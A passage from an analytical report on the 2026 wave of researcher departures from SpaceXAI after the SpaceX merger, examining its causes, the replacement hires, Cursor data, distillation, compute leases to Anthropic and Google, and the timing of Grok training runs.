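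The memo also shows that a pretraining lead controlled only part of the work that goes into a base model. Business Insider reported that Aman Madaan would oversee data pipelines and training workflows. Matt Monson and Daniel Dueri, both software directors from SpaceX, led data and compute infrastructure respectively. This makes a core pretraining team of a few people less alarming, but choices about data, hardware and model design affect each other, and several of the managers who had to coordinate them were new to the lab.

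### When Zhuang left and where he went

The date of Zhuang's exit is not public. The Information counted departures since SpaceX bought the lab, so if he was among them, he left between 2 February and the publication of its report in May. His website still named xAI as his employer on 30 May, but this is weak evidence that he was still there, because the newest model he listed was nearly two years old.

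His destination is unknown too. Some of his colleagues went to Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, but Briefs did not link him to either company. He has made no known public comment on leaving.

It is also unclear whether he resigned. The Information's count, based on several people with knowledge of the moves, combined layoffs, firings and voluntary departures. Briefs wrote that Zhuang "walked", which suggests that he chose to leave, but one word in a summary is not enough to establish that or explain why.

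The damage is hard to judge without knowing when Zhuang left. If he left in May, he could have helped design Grok-5, which was in training by 1 June, and could have spent several weeks handing over to Chaplot. If he left in February, the lab had longer to adapt before Grok-5's training began, but Chaplot would have arrived too late to learn from him directly.

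## Who left, where they went and why

Zhuang was one of many people to leave SpaceXAI in the months after the merger. Almost everything public about the scale of the losses comes from Theo Wayt's report for The Information in mid-May 2026. Citing several people with knowledge of the moves, Wayt reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on the Grok models had left. Other outlets soon repeated the figure, but they relied on Wayt's reporting, so their articles don't independently confirm it.

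The total is easy to misread because it includes people the company laid off or fired. Ashraf (2026), in *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit*, began a summary of the report by saying that more than 50 people had left to join other technology firms, and mentioned the layoffs and firings only afterward. The breakdown is not public, and it matters because the lab probably wanted to keep the people who resigned, whereas its managers thought it could do without those they dismissed.

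Only a minority of the people who left have a known destination. According to Ashraf's account of the report, Meta had hired at least 11 researchers and engineers from the lab since February, and Thinking Machines Lab had hired at least seven. Those 18 people are at most about a third of those who left. Anthropic had hired at least two former employees in 2026, but they may have left xAI in January, before the count began. Several others joined rival labs or started their own companies.

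### Losses by group

Pretraining was reportedly among the worst-hit groups, but its earlier size is not public, so it is unclear what share of the team left before only a "handful" remained. Kroiss, who left in March, reported directly to Musk, according to Telecom Live's *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs*. With Zhuang gone too, pretraining had probably lost two people in less than four months, both of whom journalists had called its leader.

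Some people with relevant experience remained elsewhere in the lab. Ze Liu, who joined in April 2024, had contributed to Grok-2 and Grok 3 and worked on pretraining for Grok's voice mode. Jie Huang had worked since July 2024 on post-training and on mid-training, the further training on selected data between pretraining and post-training. Both were still there when SpaceX listed its shares in June, according to 凤凰网's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese-language article about engineers who stayed. They could have helped a depleted pretraining team, although neither is known to have run the pretraining of a main Grok model.

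According to Ashraf, the leaders of the coding, world-model and voice groups all left in the first two weeks of May. Coding had already lost at least one leader that spring. Kroiss took charge of it in February and was on his way out in March. Executives had called coding a priority, but it had some of the least stable leadership in the lab.

The world-model group lost its leader less than eight months before the date Musk had set for releasing an AI-generated game. The related video group, Grok Imagine, had already lost Guodong Zhang in March. It still had experienced people in June, including Liu and Long Zhao, a former Google DeepMind researcher. But the company later laid off about 60 people who worked on Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

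It is unclear who ran the voice group in May. Aman Madaan led both the main model and voice in February, but by April he was overseeing data pipelines and training workflows, so someone else may have taken over voice by then.

### The co-founders and other named leavers

Wayt counted the 11 co-founders other than Musk separately from the 50. Kyle Kosic was the first co-founder to leave, returning to OpenAI in April 2024. Fortune (2024) found that xAI had featured him in an investor slide deck during the fundraising that followed. The company announced a $6 billion round about a month after he left, so his departure evidently did not deter investors.

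In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) named several of the people who left later and dated Christian Szegedy's exit to February 2025. In *Elon Musk’s xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*, Wayt dated it to May. May is perhaps more likely, because Wayt was writing only three months afterward.

The table below lists the co-founders first, followed by three other employees.

| Person | Role at the lab | Left | Destination or stated reason |
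|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | April 2024 | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Researcher | February or May 2025 | Not confirmed |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Own venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Researcher | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | Led reasoning | 9 February 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Not confirmed |
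| Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | March 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Guodong Zhang | Led Imagine | 12 March 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Manuel Kroiss | Led coding and infrastructure; also called pretraining lead | March 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Ross Nordeen | Operations, working closely with Musk | 27 March 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Zeeshan Patel | Engineer on Imagine | January 2026 | Not confirmed |
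| Hang Gao | Technical staff | February 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Juntang Zhuang | Called pretraining lead | By mid-May 2026 | Not confirmed |

The dates for Wu, Ba and Zhang are when they announced their exits. The table leaves out the three group leaders who left in May, because their names are unconfirmed. The reported departure of Dustin Tran, who led post-training, is also unconfirmed.

Only three co-founders left in xAI's first two and three-quarter years. Eight more left between January and March 2026, seven of them in the seven weeks after Wu's announcement on 9 February. Whatever drove people out either began or got much worse around the time of the merger.

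The table is a poor guide to the 50. Wayt's total excludes the co-founders, and Patel left before the merger, so only Gao and Zhuang could be among the 50. Senior people are also more likely to get press coverage, and they may have left for different reasons than the engineers who worked for them.

### How large a share of the lab left

According to Ashraf, xAI had 200 researchers in late 2025. Fifty exits would be a quarter of that number, but the 50 include engineers who may not have been among the 200.

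The share is smaller when measured against all xAI staff other than AI tutors, the people who write and label training data. Orland (2026), in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, reported that xAI had 1,200 employees in March 2025, of whom 900 were AI tutors. That leaves about 300 others, and 50 is a sixth of 300. These figures were almost a year old at the time of the merger, and some of the 300 may not have worked on models.

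The tutors don't belong in this comparison because a finance or science expert who writes training examples can't take over from an engineer who keeps a pretraining run going. Including them would make the loss look smaller still, since the lab's human data team had hundreds of members in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

If a quarter of the 200 researchers left, about 150 remained, not counting new hires. That is far more than the 23 core members the K2 team had for pretraining, but reportedly very few of SpaceXAI's remaining researchers belonged to its core pretraining team. The company could move people over from other groups, but they would need time to learn the work, and those groups had lost people too.

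### Turnover at rival labs

AI researchers often change employers, so some of these exits would probably have happened under any management. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) gives retention rates of 67% for OpenAI's researchers and 78% for Google DeepMind's, but not the period they cover. If these are annual rates, OpenAI would lose about 10% of its researchers in 14 weeks at a steady pace, and DeepMind would lose under 7%. SpaceXAI lost roughly 17–25% in about the same time. If the rates cover more than a year, the gap is wider.

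This comparison is rough. SpaceXAI's losses came during a reorganization and may not have continued at the same pace all year. DeepMind also enforces non-compete clauses of six to 12 months on full salary, which give its researchers a reason to stay whether or not they like working there. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that something particular to SpaceXAI added to the normal movement between labs.

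Thinking Machines Lab is a closer parallel. Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, turned down a reported $1 billion offer from Meta for the company, and Meta then recruited members of its founding team one by one. By April 2026 the company had lost most of that team, with five members gone to Meta, three back at OpenAI, and Devendra Chaplot at xAI. The company was still operating under Murati, with experienced replacements in other senior jobs, and was hiring from SpaceXAI in the same months.

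Some people moved more than once. Luke Metz, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and had joined Meta by August, as MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported. *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) noted that Meta also lost several of the researchers it hired in 2025 within months. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI research and infrastructure units.

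SpaceXAI differs from these labs mainly in that it lost every founder except Musk, who was also running several other companies. Thinking Machines kept its chief executive and at least one other prominent researcher from its early days, John Schulman.

### Musk's rebuilding of the lab

No single cause accounts for both who left and when. The most plausible explanation is that Musk's overhaul of the lab forced some people out and unsettled others, who could easily find work elsewhere. Long hours probably made them more willing to leave.

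The overhaul is the best-documented of these causes. Bloomberg reported that Musk told staff at the all-hands meeting on 11 February that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". By mid-March he had brought in managers from SpaceX and Tesla to audit the lab, and they dismissed several employees whose work they found inadequate. The Financial Times first reported this, and Reuters summarized its report in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). According to that account, Musk was unhappy with the coding division and pushed out more of the co-founders.

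If the overhaul were the main cause, most exits would be involuntary and would cluster soon after the audit, in the teams that had disappointed Musk. The events of March fit this pattern well. The Next Web named Grok's weak coding performance as the immediate trigger for that round of cuts, and Zhang and Dai left the same week the news came out.

The May exits fit this explanation less well. Two months had passed since the audit, and the voice group had no comparable record of failure. SpaceX praised the speed of the group's work in its June share filing. The second overhaul, which Nicolls announced in April, could explain some of these exits, because new managers often bring in their own people.

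Meta and Thinking Machines hired 18 of the people who left, presumably because they thought them good. That also counts against the idea that the lab was mostly removing weak performers. But people are sometimes dismissed for reasons unrelated to their technical ability. Barret Zoph reportedly lost his job at Thinking Machines over what the company called "unethical conduct", and OpenAI rehired him immediately.

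Musk had a reasonable case for making changes. The next major Grok was already late when SpaceX took over, and the lab's president wrote in April that it was behind its competitors. Keeping the same people in the same jobs would also have been risky. Musk compared the rebuilding to an earlier one at Tesla (Fortune, 2026), and Tesla later became one of the world's most valuable companies. But that is only one example, and Musk had an obvious reason to choose a successful one.

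Musk's account is least convincing about the leaders. Three of the four people he put in charge of the new teams in February had left or were leaving by the end of March. Even if the lab had been badly built, he had just chosen these people to rebuild it. Either he changed his mind about them within weeks or they decided they did not want the job, and both possibilities point to trouble with the overhaul.

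The leavers' public statements reveal little about why they left. Ba thanked Musk and promised to "stay close as a friend of the team". Wu wrote that a small team with AI could now "move mountains", which suggests a plan to start something new. People who leave a prominent company usually write polite farewells, whether or not they chose to go. Ba and Wu also probably held shares in a company that was about to go public, which would have given them a financial reason not to criticize it. xAI did not immediately respond when Nolan asked about the departures.

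### Long hours, deadlines and safety disputes

The Information described a culture of extreme overwork and treated it as a likely factor in the departures, according to Ashraf. In March, insiders had also blamed burnout and Musk's management style, The Next Web reported. The Daily Beast, citing the Financial Times, reported that staff were frustrated with leaders who overpromised to Musk. Engineers under such leaders have to meet deadlines that the leaders agreed to, perhaps without asking whether the work was technically possible.

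Patel said the video team had roughly three months to build a competitive video generator from scratch when he joined. He left after nine months. Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk’s xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026) reported his farewell post, in which he mentioned late nights and demanding timelines but also thanked his colleagues for their support. He did not give the hours as his reason for leaving.

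Long hours alone can't explain why so many people left in one particular spring, because the lab had worked to tight deadlines since its first months, when it trained the original Grok in about two months. Overwork should cause people to leave steadily, starting well before any change of owner, with the most tired going first. Some exits fit this pattern. Yang and Patel left in January, and by 11 February at least six researchers besides Wu and Ba had announced exits within a few weeks.

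Exhaustion could have made other pressures to leave harder to resist. Someone worn out by a year of deadlines is more likely to accept a rival's offer, or to resign when a new manager demands even more speed. Pretraining is especially tiring because hardware faults and loss spikes also happen at night and on weekends. No public evidence shows that exhaustion is why the pretraining team shrank.

A person's next job is also not much evidence of whether stress drove them out. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, stepped down in July 2026 because of stress and illness and rejoined OpenAI within days (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Some of the 11 people who went to Meta could also have left because of stress. Weng's case also shows that strain was not limited to Musk's lab.

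Disagreement over safety is another possible motive, but the evidence for it comes from an earlier period. In June 2026 a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety. He was about to present them to xAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). In the winter of 2025–26, the lab faced an international outcry over sexualized images made with Grok. The outcry may have made some employees want to leave, but none of the named leavers gave it as a reason.

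### Offers from rivals

Meta could afford very large pay packages for the people it wanted. It reportedly gave Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package worth $1.5 billion over six years. Sam Altman has acknowledged that top researchers were offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Most Grok engineers would have received far less, but Ashraf's summary mentions substantial packages for people leaving SpaceXAI.

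If such offers were the main cause, the people who left would have scarce skills and would move directly to a few rich employers. The concentration of known hires at Meta fits this, as does the reported loss of pretraining staff, since few people have trained a model on tens of thousands of chips. But at least two-thirds of those who left have no publicly known link to Meta or Thinking Machines, and an offer may come after someone has decided to leave.

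Meta's money can't by itself explain why people began leaving xAI for Meta in 2026. Competition for researchers was already intense in 2025 and Meta was hiring aggressively, but xAI still recruited well. Business Insider reported that xAI had hired more than ten people from Meta since the start of that year. One of them, Ronghang Hu, had helped build Meta's well-known image-segmentation models and moved to xAI in November. Wayt found that at least 19 former Google researchers and engineers had joined xAI by August. The lab had probably become a less attractive place to work by 2026.

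The hires by Thinking Machines support the same conclusion. The young company had recently lost much of its own founding team, and people who joined it gave up any unvested SpaceX shares only months before SpaceX's public listing. Some may have expected Thinking Machines' stock to rise faster than SpaceX's, while others may have wanted to work with particular colleagues or have more say over their research.

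### Shares and the June listing

AI labs usually pay employees partly in shares that vest, meaning employees gain full ownership of them in stages over several years. Those who leave normally keep their vested shares and lose the rest. xAI employees had held SpaceX shares since the merger, and the June listing would let them sell these on the public market, although companies commonly bar employees from selling for some months after a listing.

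Employees with a lot of unvested stock had a strong reason to stay, while those whose shares had mostly vested could leave before the listing and still benefit from it. The merger may even have made leaving easier for long-serving staff, because their shares no longer depended on Grok's success alone.

Employees who left early could still make a large gain. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each, and they closed at $160.95 on the first day, up 19%. According to 凤凰网, more than 4,400 current and former employees became millionaires on paper. Juan Hernandez, a former SpaceX welder, still held 6,500 shares, worth about $877,500 at the offering price. Former xAI employees with vested shares would have benefited too.

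If vesting mattered a lot, the longest-serving people should have left first. The rush of co-founder exits from February fits this, since most of them had been there for nearly three years. The engineers who stayed fit it only partly. Hu had joined only in November 2025 and probably had little vested stock, which gave him a strong reason to stay. But Liu and Huang also stayed, and each had been at the lab for about two years.

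TBPN Digest's *xAI reorganizes and loses half its founding team after SpaceX merger* (2026) attributed the February exits to a more direct incentive, an offer of cash payouts to executives as part of the merger. That would explain why Wu and Ba left within ten days of the deal. However, the source is weak. It misspells Ba's name as "Bhatt", and stronger reports on the merger do not mention such an offer. The offer would also explain little about why the researchers and engineers in Wayt's count left, since most of them were not executives.

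Anyone who resigned in April or May with a lot of unvested stock gave up a potentially large sum weeks before the listing. People rarely do that without a good alternative or a strong wish to leave. Rivals can replace the lost shares with their own, which is another reason Meta's money mattered more than it would have in a calmer year. Zhuang had been at the lab for at least 18 months. On a typical four-year schedule, more than a third of his first grant would have vested, but his terms are private.

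## How the company replaced people and divided its chips

SpaceXAI filled many of the gaps with managers and programmers from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, and with people from Cursor. They knew a lot about large engineering projects and coding tools, but few had publicly documented pretraining experience. In the same months, SpaceX rented much of its computing power to Anthropic and Google, two of Grok's main competitors, and some observers began to doubt that the company still meant to build leading models.

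### Who was left to run pretraining

Nicolls put Devendra Chaplot in charge of pretraining in April. Chaplot is the only known replacement with a clear background in AI research at other labs. No later pretraining lead is publicly known, but the company laid off about ten more people and restructured the Grok team in May, so Chaplot's role may have changed.

Almost nothing is public about any engineers hired to work under him. This is weak evidence that there were none, because labs rarely announce ordinary hires, and journalists write more about people leaving a troubled company than about people joining it. The team may have recovered further than news coverage suggests.

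### Managers from SpaceX

In June, Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who had been at SpaceX since 2021, took over the human data team, which employs the AI tutors. Bloomberg reported that he replaced Diego Pasini, a college-aged engineer who had spent a year and a half at xAI.

A good manager can make such a team more productive by recruiting the right experts, setting clear standards and catching careless work. But Garabedian would have depended on researchers to tell him which skills the model lacked. His appointment also did little for pretraining, which needs far more text than a few hundred people could write. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that hiring for the team paused in June, so the company was not trying to make up for lost researchers by hiring more tutors.

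Musk also replaced several leaders of the teams that build the data centers with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses, after concerns about civil engineering, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. SpaceX's experience is more relevant to this work, since a data center needs power, cooling and construction on a tight schedule. On an earnings call in August, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts of compute at the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier. The company could clearly add chips quickly, but its low utilization had shown that training well on them requires different skills.

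### The software rewrite

Starlink and Starship programmers also joined a project to rewrite the lab's training, reinforcement learning and inference software from scratch in C and C++. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Musk described the project in December and said it had taken about six to eight months. If it had just ended when he spoke, it began between April and June, around the time of the exits.

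C and C++ give programmers close control over memory and timing, so they are common in spacecraft and network equipment. Most AI researchers write in Python because it is quicker to change. The gain from switching to C or C++ is limited because fast compiled programs already do the heavy arithmetic for Python training code. A rewrite mainly helps with other work, such as moving data, coordinating chips and restarting after failures.

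That work can still be worth billions of dollars to a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. If chips spend 60 seconds of every 100 calculating and 40 waiting, software that halves the waiting lets them finish the same work in 80 seconds, so the lab gets 25% more training from the same hardware.

Rewriting all three programs together may also have made reinforcement learning more stable. During this stage, inference software generates the model's attempts at a task, and training software adjusts the parameters. If the two programs round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and over many steps the mismatch can disrupt training. Programs that share underlying code are easier to keep consistent.

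Starlink's programmers were well suited to much of this because they had experience with software that keeps thousands of machines working together, and with faults that nobody can fix by hand. They were less prepared for errors that make a model slightly worse without stopping the run. Engineers usually look for these errors by training the same small model on the old and new software and comparing the losses. It takes pretraining experience to judge whether a half-percent difference in loss comes from noise or from a bug that will ruin a larger run.

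The rewrite therefore partly made up for the loss of infrastructure engineers, but it gave the remaining pretraining specialists extra work because they had to check it. It also came too late to help much in 2026. Grok-5 was in training by 1 June, when the new software was at most a couple of months old, so that run presumably started on the old version. Musk expected the benefits to reach new models gradually.

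### Cursor's people and data

SpaceX's largest purchase of outside talent was Cursor. The Information reported around March that two senior Cursor leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, were joining xAI and would report directly to Musk. Musk had just told a conference that the lab was "currently behind on coding", and he expected it to overtake its competitors by the middle of the year.

In April SpaceX went further and agreed to work with Cursor as a company. Under the deal, SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in 2026 or pay $10 billion for the joint work. In June it chose to buy Cursor, and it completed the purchase in mid-August, paying entirely in its own shares. The price was about 3% of SpaceX's $1.77 trillion value at its listing, but nearly a quarter of what SpaceX had paid for all of xAI in February.

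Cursor could supply data on how programmers work, which public code collections mostly lack. A public repository contains finished programs and a record of changes, but rarely shows what the programmer was trying to do at each moment. A coding assistant can record the programmer's request, the files the model read, the edit it proposed, the error messages that followed, and whether the programmer kept the edit.

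Late in pretraining, such records can teach a base model to predict the next step of a long programming job, as well as the next line of a file. In reinforcement learning, they provide realistic tasks, and the fact that a programmer accepted an edit is some evidence that it was good, though people also accept code with mistakes.

SpaceXAI used Cursor data to train Grok 4.5, according to *the warring states period frontier labs edition*, an essay on competition among AI companies. The data must have reached the lab through the April partnership rather than the acquisition, which the essay credits, because Grok 4.5 came out in July, before the acquisition closed.

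Records from a coding tool could not replace the rest of the pretraining mixture, because a base model also needs text on many other subjects, such as medicine and history, and the records contain little of it. Business customers often forbid suppliers to train on their code, which further limited how much of the data SpaceXAI could use.

Cursor's staff were not an obvious replacement for the pretraining team either. The Information described Milich and Ginsberg as hires to improve coding, and neither is publicly known for pretraining work. There is also no public evidence that anyone else at Cursor had pretrained a model of Grok's size. Cursor's staff would have known which mistakes annoy programmers and how to test a coding agent, which is most useful in post-training. That knowledge could make a given base model considerably better at programming, the weakness that worried Musk most.

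The purchase also brought staffing problems. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report by The Information that 45 people had left Cursor since April, although hiring had increased its headcount. News reports in May had described a similar number of researchers and engineers leaving the lab. It is unclear how many of the 45 worked on models, so Cursor's loss may have been less serious than the lab's.

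Cursor's flow of data also depended on programmers continuing to use the product, and many of them wanted models from other companies. In August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, saying that Musk's companies had broken contracts. It reversed the decision on 2 December. Even SpaceXAI's programmers had often preferred Anthropic's Claude to Grok, according to a Bloomberg report that Pearl cites.

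### Distillation from OpenAI's models

In April, during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. He added that AI companies generally do this to each other.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training reduces the loss

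L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 30%, the student learns that both words fit and that one is somewhat more likely.

An outside company usually can't get all of these probabilities from a commercial model. But it can send the model questions, collect the written answers, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. The student then trains on only one word at each position, so it needs more examples to learn the same thing. This is still much cheaper than paying experts to write every answer, and a small team can do it.

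Distillation can therefore make up for some lost post-training work, and a lab can also use AI-written text in pretraining, as Arcee did on a large scale. But a team can't learn from distillation how to keep a model with trillions of parameters stable on a new cluster. The student model also picks up the teacher model's mistakes. A lab that mostly copies its competitors' answers will find it hard to overtake them, although reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions can make a student better than its teacher.

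Musk's testimony concerned how xAI had already developed Grok, so it doesn't show that the lab turned to distillation because people had left. If anything, it suggests that part of Grok's earlier quality came from outside the company. Distillation also carried a commercial risk, since OpenAI's complaint about contracts led to the threat to cut off Cursor.

### Data from failed startups and from SpaceX

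The company also looked for data its competitors did not have. In September Constantin summarized a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had discussed buying customer and operational records from troubled or defunct startups. The talks were informal and might not lead to a purchase.

Office records could be useful because the public web contains few examples of ordinary work inside a company. An email chain about a late delivery shows how people divide a task, notice a mistake and settle a dispute. An AI agent that does office work needs to handle these situations.

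But the quantities are small by pretraining standards. Constantin compares the idea to Google's $10 million offer for the records of Spirit, a collapsed airline. Those records included 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. If an email averages 200 tokens and a message 20, the archive has about 30 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2% of the unique text in Reflection's Beam mixture. SpaceXAI would need hundreds of such archives to change the overall mixture much. They would be more useful late in training, when a small amount of well-chosen text can have a larger effect.

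Privacy law is another obstacle, especially in Europe, where a bankrupt company can't sell personal data it had no right to share. Ireland's data regulator had been investigating since April 2025 whether it was lawful to train Grok on Europeans' X posts.

SpaceX's archives avoid some of these problems. On the August call, Musk promised to train Grok-5 on all the data the company had produced over roughly 25 years, and predicted that this would make Grok "by far the best engineer". No competitor has the same test reports and design records. But much of the archive is probably sensor readings and drawings, which engineers would have to convert or select carefully before a language model could learn from them. US export rules also restrict the sharing of rocket technology, so the company might have to leave some of the most valuable material out of a public model.

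All of these sources would also add to the pretraining data team's work. Buying more data without enough people to select and test it could even slow a lab down.

### What SpaceX rented out

In May, SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, less than three months after Musk had called it "evil". The first announcement covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips with 300 megawatts of power, essentially all of the original Colossus. The Information noted that this was about a sixth of OpenAI's server capacity at the end of 2025.

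SpaceX's securities filings give the main terms of its agreements with Anthropic and Google. Willison (2026) quotes the Anthropic passage, which also covers some capacity at Colossus II. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports the Google terms. SpaceX disclosed further contracts on the August call but did not name the customers.

| Customer | Payment | Period | Known exit terms |
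|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 | Through May 2029 | Either side may leave with 90 days' notice |
| Google | $920 million a month | October 2026 to June 2029 | Google could leave if SpaceX did not provide the chips by 30 September 2026 |
| Not named | $6.7 billion in total | Six months, starting in October 2026 | Not public |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued the Anthropic deal at nearly $45 billion if it ran its full length. But Musk called it a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. By his description, the firm commitment was for about nine months and at most about $11 billion.

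The arrangement grew during the year. By November, Anthropic was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity Anthropic had ordered, according to a New York Times report summarized in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). The same report put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month, but the $920 million in the filing is the better figure for what Google originally agreed to pay.

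Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the AI segment's revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking Starlink's. Udinmwen wrote that SpaceX made more than half its money from renting out computing power, but that share appears to count the whole AI segment, which also includes Grok, X and Cursor.

### Spare chips or a source of money

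*Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (Krietzberg, 2026) raised the possibility that Musk was moving away from the lab's original mission. Renting out chips would be part of a retreat if SpaceX gave up computing power that Grok needed. It could also be a sensible use for chips that Grok couldn't run on, or a way to earn money for larger training runs later. These motives can overlap, and their importance may have changed between May and November.

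Spare capacity best explains the first Anthropic deal. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the original Colossus to its other data centers. Both problems greatly slow a large training run, because every chip has to wait for the slowest. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among separate groups of chips, so the same building could be worth more to Anthropic, which urgently needed capacity for its growing number of users.

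Grok also had relatively few users. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok had 3% of web traffic to chatbots, compared with 65% for ChatGPT and 22% for Gemini. A less popular chatbot needs fewer chips for inference. The exits may also have left the company with more spare chips, because a lab with few pretraining specialists can manage fewer large experiments at once. However, no public evidence shows that the exits influenced the deal.

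The short lease also fits this explanation. Musk wrote that SpaceX asked for it because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He wrote this shortly before the share sale and had reason to reassure investors about Grok. But the 90-day exit in the filing did give SpaceX a way to recover the chips.

Money was clearly a motive as well. The AI segment was losing billions of dollars, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that the deal turned unused compute into revenue just before the listing. In August SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year. If that continued, SpaceX could use the income from chips it rented out to buy a second set for itself.

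SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing infrastructure in the second quarter, about twice as much as in the first, and expected similar total capital spending in each of the next two quarters. At the later rates, Anthropic and Google would together pay about $12 billion a quarter, enough to cover roughly three-quarters of such spending, not counting electricity and other running costs.

Still, SpaceX did not need the rent to afford Grok's next training run. The share sale had raised about $85.7 billion, and the company had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. After that, it could have kept many more chips for Grok if it had thought that was the best use of them. The need for money explains the May deal better than it explains the later expansion.

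### How much remained for Grok

On the August call, an analyst asked how SpaceX would divide the large amount of compute it planned to add in 2027. Musk said he expected the share used to train Grok to fall over time and guessed that it would be "maybe 10%". The rest would go to inference and to customers, who could use it to train their own models.

A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer chips. SpaceX expected to have just over 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and 10% of that would be about 200 megawatts. Musk predicted that the total at the end of 2027 would be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. 10% of that would be more than 750 megawatts, or three-quarters of all the compute SpaceX had in early 2026. If construction fell far behind schedule, Grok would get much less, unless SpaceX kept a larger share or ended some leases.

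By November, Musk was putting more emphasis on how much each chip earned. According to Faisal's summary, he told staff that this mattered more than scores on AI tests, and that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. He also reportedly renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026).

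Musk may have meant the name to shame the engineers into working harder, although it sounds like an admission of defeat. In his warning, he treated renting out chips as what happens to a lab that fails. In August he had told Cursor's staff that Grok had to catch up, and that SpaceX needed to build very advanced AI before other companies did. Nothing here suggests that he was content just to rent out chips, but Grok would apparently have to compete for them with customers who paid billions of dollars.

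Grok Imagine seems to have lost that competition. The Information reported that layoffs of around 60 people in November removed most of its team. Such heavy cuts to one of the lab's four main areas were a retreat from video and made Musk's earlier plans for AI-generated entertainment harder to carry out.

The layoffs are weaker evidence of a retreat from language models. Video generation uses a lot of compute, so cutting it could free chips and money for the main Grok model as well as for customers. SpaceX had also just spent $60 billion in shares on Cursor and months of its best programmers' time on new training software. Both investments would be strange if it planned to stop training its own models. They make more sense as part of a narrower plan to concentrate on coding and the main Grok model and rent out the chips those did not need.

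## The Grok models trained during and after the exits

Between July and September 2026, SpaceXAI released three versions of Grok. The second, Grok 4.6, came within two points of the best model on a widely used independent index, a strong result for a lab whose core pretraining team had reportedly shrunk to a handful of people. But two of the three versions shared a base model that finished pretraining in the same month as the news of the exits, so the lab had probably designed it before most of the exits.

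### The dates of the base models

Grok 4.5's base model, V9, has 1.5 trillion parameters. Musk announced in late May that V9 had finished training, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. V9 was about three times the size of v8-small, the model that then answered users on X.

The start date of the V9 run is not public. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the pretraining data, so the run probably began no earlier than that. If V9 took as long as the earlier hypothetical run on 20,000 chips (26 to 95 days, depending on utilization), it started between late February and the end of April. This estimate is rough because SpaceXAI has not disclosed the number of active parameters, and Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, says only that the lab used tens of thousands of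 Nvidia GB300 chips. If these dates are right, the team trained V9 while its members were leaving.

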